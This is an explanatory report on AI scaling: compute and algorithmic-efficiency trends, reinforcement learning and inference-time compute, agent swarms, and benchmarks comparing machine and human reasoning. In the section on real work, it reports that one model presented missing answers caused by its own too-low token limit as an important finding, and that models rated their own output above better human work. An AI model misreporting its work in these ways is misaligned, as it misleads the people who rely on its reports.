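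The rates of November 2026 make that uncertainty look greater. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which says that speeding up the build-out from here would take dramatic economic changes. Even at the present pace, if chip sales grow 2.5-fold and performance per dollar 1.49-fold each year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year. After three years, it would reach $4.7 trillion, roughly 15% of current US GDP. Companies might spend that much if AI were replacing a large part of the workforce, but not if it were only providing chatbots and coding assistants.

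The length of training runs is likely to be the first limit, in about 2027, and it will slow growth without stopping it. Power still looks like the tightest physical constraint. But financing could end the fivefold growth trend before any developer reaches the physical limits, and it is the only constraint that can tighten within weeks.

### Getting more out of the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance than it needed at some earlier date. If a model that took 10^26 FLOP last year takes a third of that now, efficiency has risen threefold. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute:

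effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain since the reference date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain from benchmark results. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, covering 179 models. They then assumed that a model's place on this scale is

S = k × ln F + b

where F is its training FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, since each family used one recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept its old methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much compute to make the same progress.

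The estimated gain depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI used a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 6, in its work on run length. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, found estimates in the literature ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, the low figure compounds to a factor of 27 and the high one to a factor of 216,000. Some of the disagreement is about what to count, since an estimate based on pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. A central figure between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for recent years, but the evidence doesn't support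 a more precise one.

### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

An older estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. The paper treated the gain as about the same for small and large training runs, after finding little sign that the exponents in the scaling laws had changed.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where those gains came from. They took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the measured gains came to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient than the older baseline design. Even with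 generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Most of the rest appeared to come from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, and the gap kept widening. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute. They attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms) to two changes, the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data.

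The largest networks tested had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. If it is roughly right, much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress depended on increases in computing power, and a laboratory with little compute would have gained far less from the same ideas. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point, because gains over the LSTM grow with each larger training run, while gains over an early transformer barely grow.

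*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If it instead equals min(A, T) × T, then with T at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Raising T to 100 as well increases capability to 10,000. Under this formula, a sudden leap in algorithms would not increase capability until training compute also grew.

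The paper also offers a different reading of Gundlach's result. Developers knew their budgets were growing, so they may have looked for ideas that work at large scale and neglected ideas that help small runs. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could turn to the neglected ideas. The evidence is not enough to show which reading is right, because the industry has never gone through a long period without growth in compute.

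### Anthropic's disclosure

All these estimates depend on knowing how much compute each model used. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which showed that outsiders had misjudged the compute use of one leading company. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the subject had become too important to stay quiet about. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he cannot see their figures.

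The fivefold trend in training compute may well continue, since it is based on the five largest training runs, whoever makes them. But it no longer tracks the best models very closely. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which was a year older and less capable.

For estimates of efficiency, the correction points upwards. Suppose outsiders credited a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it had really used 10^26. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, its methods would then deserve a b that is 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, higher. At the average rate of progress, that is about seven months' worth of better methods that nobody had noticed. (It also means that a law which counts only FLOP can miss a strong model.)

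Compute continues to matter. McCandlish still describes it as an important foundation for AI research, and Denain and Wu's figures may help explain why. If final training runs take only a tenth to a quarter of a developer's research compute, the developer can use most of its hardware to find better methods and then train a fairly small model with them. Final runs could stay below 10^26 FLOP for years while total use of compute rose steeply.

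### How long would a thousandfold rise take?

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of h, effective compute grows by a factor of g × h, and a thousandfold rise takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln(g × h) years. The fast case below uses Epoch AI's trend for training compute and Ho and colleagues' central estimate for efficiency. In the slow case, training compute grows no faster than chip sales, and efficiency triples each year.

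| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per year | 5× | 2.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 6× | 3× |
| Effective compute, per year | 30× | 7.5× |
| Time to 1,000× | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Rise in physical compute by then | 26× | 23× |

Counting from December 2026, the thousandfold rise arrives at the end of 2028 in the fast case and in the spring of 2030 in the slow one. Physical compute rises only about 25-fold in either case. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 25-fold rise gives a training run of a little over 10^28 FLOP, near the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of what a single campus could power.

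At the slow rate, physical compute alone would take 7.5 years to grow a thousandfold, and efficiency alone would take 6.3. The calculation treats the two as independent, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a hardware slowdown would also slow efficiency gains, and the slow case would take longer than 3.4 years. AI systems that do a growing share of the research could instead push efficiency growth above either rate.

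A millionfold rise takes twice as long, about four years in the fast case. By then the largest run would be about 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP, somewhat more than is likely to be feasible by 2030 according to the 2024 analysis.

### Physical limits

*AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that finds chips could still become at least 50 times more energy efficient. The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that pace a 50-fold gain would take about 16 years.

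A more fundamental limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 drawing 700 watts uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

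That comparison overstates the room for improvement, since one such operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is a rough guess for ordinary circuits, the gap is still a factor of about 240,000. A run of 10^29 FLOP at the limit would then use about as much electricity as eight American households do in a year, whereas H100s would need around 19 terawatt-hours. No ordinary chip will get near this limit, because transistors need well above the minimum energy to switch reliably, and a large part of a chip's energy goes into moving data along wires, which Landauer's bound does not cover.

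The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a signal in optical fibre about 20. A message between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes about 10 milliseconds for the round trip, however good the equipment. This delay hardly matters for training steps that last several seconds, but to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, like the one Bostrom imagined, it would seem like almost three hours. Such a mind would have to be physically compact, or else work more like a group of separate minds that send messages to each other.

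### Quantum, neuromorphic and reversible computing

Quantum computers use states that can combine many possibilities at once. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, they need vastly fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. The gain is smaller for searching an unstructured set of options. Grover's algorithm searches a trillion options in about a million steps, but each step on an error-corrected quantum computer would be far slower than a step on a normal chip, which could cancel much of the benefit.

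Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers while processing trillions of tokens. Just loading the data into a quantum computer would take time proportional to the amount of data, and no known quantum algorithm offers a practical speed-up for the whole training process. Quantum computers are more likely to help AI indirectly, for example by producing accurate chemical data for models to train on.

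Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain. They keep memory and calculation in the same place, which reduces the energy spent on moving data, the main weakness of current hardware. Many also have artificial neurons that use power only when they fire. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so large savings are possible in principle. However, the savings are greatest when few neurons are active at a time, and today's frontier models keep most of their circuits busy with dense arithmetic that conventional AI chips already do well. Developers would probably have to redesign the models to suit the chips. Neuromorphic hardware would make a model cheaper to run, but would not by itself make it reason more like a person.

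Reversible computing is the only one of the three that could get below Landauer's bound, because the bound applies to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Engineers have built small test circuits on this principle. The energy lost per operation falls roughly in line with the speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but it takes ten times as many circuits to do the same work at the same rate. That could be worthwhile if power stayed scarce and chips became very cheap, but few developers would choose it at present chip prices.

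## Buying better answers with longer thinking

A developer trains a model once, but can use more compute each time the model runs. The model can write a longer chain of thought, try the same problem many times, or split the work among many copies of itself. Longer chains of thought improve answers mainly because reinforcement learning has trained models to use them.

### How a model learns to reason at length

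Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. In their standard setup, each batch contains 48 problems and the model makes 16 attempts at each. An attempt can include up to 12,288 tokens of thinking, followed by a solution. A program marks the final answer, but nobody marks the steps in between. (This is one reason to ask whether overseers can trust what a model writes while it thinks.)

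The training program then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all 16 attempts

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. This method is crude, because a pointless remark in a right attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many thousands of attempts, though, habits that help, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach, become more common. If longer attempts succeed more often, the model also learns to write more. Khatri and colleagues had to stop overlong attempts by inserting a message that time was up.

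If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. This partly supports Pachocki's view, in OpenAI's essay, that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that pretraining created. But Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, ProRL, in which a small model developed solution strategies beyond those of its base model after 16,000 GPU-hours of training.

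The first reasoning models needed little of this training. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or $200,000 at $2 an hour. Those GPU-hours were 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining.

### What a longer chain of thought brings

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord worked out the returns from charts the companies published. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80% as OpenAI gave it 100 times as much inference compute. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points. Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores rise more slowly or level off before reaching 80%.

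Ord also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which probably shares its base model but had not learned to reason at length. With chains of thought of equal length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its improvement came from its ability to make good use of chains about 30 times longer.

### Kaplan's comparison of loss and capability

In December 2026 Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. The table combines his figures, as IT之家 reported them, with scores from Epoch AI's public index, the ECI.

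| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but are 22 AECI points apart. For comparison, 20 points on the public index separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

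Better pretraining helps too, as shown by GPT-4.5's score, which is 10 points higher than GPT-4o's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

Kaplan credits large-scale reinforcement learning with these gains. But o1 and o3 also think for much longer than GPT-4o during the tests, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. Ord's analysis of the two Sonnet models suggests that a large part of the difference comes from longer thinking, which users pay for each time they ask a question.

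### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that analysts can estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

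The change dates to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which slightly weakens the case that reasoning models caused it. In Epoch AI's data, the best score had already risen from 127 for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 132 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, and neither was a reasoning model. But the margins of error on those two scores overlap, so the real change could have come some months later. The comparison between 14 and 6 points also probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, since the leading companies put much of their effort into reasoning models after 2024.

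Both measures are also limited because they use similar kinds of task. Lee points out that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning. The data for individual companies are sparse, but reinforcement learning explains this pattern better than an industry-wide speed-up would.

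### The price of more reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues describe the returns to reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the fitted values, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice M and 99% at ten times M.

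A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. The best method had a ceiling of about 61% on problems held back from training. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of thought during training also raised it, as did using a larger model, which overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

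*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a simpler equation, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, fits just as well over the range that most researchers can afford. The flattening comes only late in training. Both equations made reliable forecasts for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Beyond that range the equations diverge, so neither is much use for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase.

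Ord's estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs is discouraging. In OpenAI's charts, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. A tenfold increase in this training therefore improves the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. One cause is that the model may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether its answer was right. Ord says it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP this way as it does from predicting text.

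On Khatri's curve, by contrast, a fourfold increase in compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. The two results don't really conflict, because Khatri and colleagues trained a single model on a fixed set of problems and tested it on similar ones, whereas Ord's figures come from two successive OpenAI models and a separate competition.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile even with poor returns while it was a small part of the total cost. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million, reinforcement learning costs $1 million, and running the model for customers costs $1 billion a year. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds a one-time cost of $9 million, while getting the same improvement from longer thinking would triple the cost of running the model, adding $2 billion a year. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, the next tenfold increase adds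 $900 million, which may still be worth paying, but the one after that adds $9 billion and probably isn't worth it.

Ord reached a similar conclusion, expecting perhaps one or two more jumps before cheap growth ended. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had also forecast in 2025 that reinforcement learning would soon use so much of total training compute that it could grow no faster than the total.

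According to nostalgebraist, the best ECI score has nevertheless kept rising at a roughly constant rate since 2024. This doesn't show that Ord was wrong about the price, because other things were improving too. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord's broader worry that companies were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence now looks premature.

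### Many attempts at the same problem

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a developer can run it many times and choose the best answer. How well this works depends on the method of choosing. With a perfectly reliable checker, one right answer among n attempts is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

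Without a checker, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. Suppose there are two problems and each attempt costs $1. On the first problem, 30% of attempts are right, 20% make the same mistake, and the rest give wrong answers that are all different. On the second, 20% are right and 30% make the same mistake.

| Attempts | Cost | First problem, checker | First problem, vote | Second problem, checker | Second problem, vote |
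|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | $10 | 97% | 66% | 89% | 32% |
| 100 | $100 | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 8% |

Voting on the second problem helps at first, because the scattered wrong answers rarely win. With 100 attempts, the common mistake is almost sure to win, so the developer gets a worse answer for $100 than for $10.

A checker also lets the developer stop at the first success, which on the second problem takes five attempts on average and costs $5. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $1,000, which is very little for an important theorem.

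Checkers make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are right, 96% of the answers it accepts are right. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, that figure falls to 9%, and extra attempts do not raise it.

The attempts may not be independent, either, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to fail on the same problems. If a model that solves 20% of a set of problems has a one-in-five chance on every problem, ten attempts and a good checker would solve 89% of them. If it always solves the same fifth and fails on the rest, ten attempts would still solve only 20%. Most models are probably somewhere in between.

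### Many agents working together

Agents can also divide a problem and exchange results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for one agent. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. It compares the potential of such swarms with that of o1's longer reasoning.

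Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that extra agents mostly produce results sooner and do much less to help a group solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings at best the same gain as the last, and often a smaller one. He adds that the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed. Finding out would require running the same model on the same problem with, say, 100 and 1,000 agents.

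Large groups can also do worse than small ones. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a study by researchers at Harvard and NTT Research in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The study shows how communication can make agents' errors more alike, though a flag game is very different from mathematical research.

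### Delay, cost and answers that nobody can check

A long chain of thought takes time because the model writes tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take less than two minutes, and a chain 30 times longer takes 50 minutes. Running separate attempts at the same time avoids most of this delay, but the developer still pays for every token. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. The average budget was three hours of computing per question at the level of its Pro service, according to thezvi in *AI #189*. That much computing is reasonable for an open problem but would be far too much for an email. A law based only on training runs would not cover it.

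Mathematics and programming suit all these methods because a computer can check proofs and run tests, both during training and when choosing among answers. For a business strategy or a piece of legal advice, the real test may come years later, if at all. Developers can ask another model to judge such work, but that model may have the same blind spots. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) reports that much effort to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks has not yet produced large gains. It also finds that even within software engineering, models that can solve open problems still show worse judgement than an intern in many areas.

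## How close machine reasoning is to human reasoning

People who say that an AI reasons like a human can mean three things. They may mean that it does equally well on the same tasks. They may mean that it behaves like a human, in that it finds the same problems hard, makes the same mistakes and learns from about as much experience. Or they may mean that something like human thought goes on inside it.

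Machine reasoning can resemble human reasoning in its results, its errors or its process, and none of these similarities implies the others. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will work out 52 − 37 as 25. A program that looks up the child's past answers in a table makes the same mistakes without subtracting. A perfect copy of a human brain running a thousand times faster would think as a person does but get very different results in a timed exam. Results are what matter for automating work, while errors and process matter more for predicting how a system will fail in untested situations.

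### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

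| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had listed no official scores for models later than GPT-5, so nobody knows how far the best current systems have moved up the scale. The scale also stops at adult competence. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics a year before AI began to solve famous open problems, so the mathematics score could not have reflected that progress.

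A bigger problem is that when the points are added up, high scores on some abilities can make up for very low scores on others. An AI with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of stricter averages, (mean of xᵖ)^(1/p), where x is the score on each ability. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. With p = 0.5 GPT-5 gets 49%, and as p approaches zero its score does too, because a zero on any one ability makes the whole average zero. Averaging GPT-5's scores over a range of values of p gives about 24%.

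Which average is right depends on how well one ability can substitute for another. Developers already compensate for models' missing long-term memory with very large context windows (the text a model can take into account at once). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which presents Google DeepMind's rival framework, instead criticizes existing schemes for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

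### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each puzzle in its first ARC-AGI test, which the researcher François Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. A test version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in late 2024, at great expense.

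The current version, which the foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers could solve every game. In the spring of 2026, the best models made almost no progress on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

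A few months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

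Astra's score depended heavily on memory. In the 99.9% run, the software around the model preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. With reasoning effort switched off, it scored 96.7% with its state preserved and 35.2% without. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a score with memory preserved is probably the fairer comparison with human performance.

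OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reported that experts questioned this claim. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR's measure of task length tries to get closer to real work. METR pays programmers to do a set of tasks, times them, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which in simplified form is

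p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᴮ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and B sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For higher success rates, the tasks must be much shorter. If B is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. The human completion times are also uncertain, since METR (2026) had measurements for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated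 that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between programmers, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

However, multiplying the length of a task by a given amount does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 is mostly within the easier range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so claims that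 progress is exponential, or that it has stalled, partly depend on the choice of scale.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

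OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sounds much more favourable, but its figures agree with Naam's. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths in these ranges are 3 and 6 hours, METR's formula gives a horizon of a little over two hours at 50% success and 17 minutes at 80%. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent that can complete some full-day tasks still fails one in five 17-minute tasks. Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

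### Work without a clear right answer

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. Progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

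Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own employees do, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standard as its staff. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

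Ordinary benchmarks rarely catch some of these kinds of failures. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still made a chart too cluttered to read. However, Epoch AI had already dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that task.

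In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Epoch AI's tasks are few and come from one small organisation, but the 17-point gap suggests that the index leaves out something employers would care about.

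In another test, described in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments competently, but they gave up on their most ambitious ideas within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest. However, Epoch AI found very similar weaknesses in newer models.

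AI has improved faster at paid work, though from a low base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the evaluators tried replacing human judges with AI, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high. Hong likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Such errors are a problem for developers who hope to train judgement by having one model grade another.

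### Do models make human mistakes?

The most ambitious attempt to match human behaviour is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice in written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than the specialised models that psychologists had built by hand. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, and its internal activity predicted human brain scans better than it had before the further training.

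Critics soon found behaviour that no human would show. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory, and it recalled 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several experiments, or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still beat the older models on some of them. A person who didn't know the task could hardly do that. The likely explanation is that people's choices follow regular patterns, such as sticking with an option that has just paid off, and Centaur can continue these patterns without understanding the task. Centaur may well be a useful forecasting tool, but because Binz and colleagues trained it to imitate people, its successes are weak evidence about how it works inside, and even weaker evidence about how ordinary language models work.

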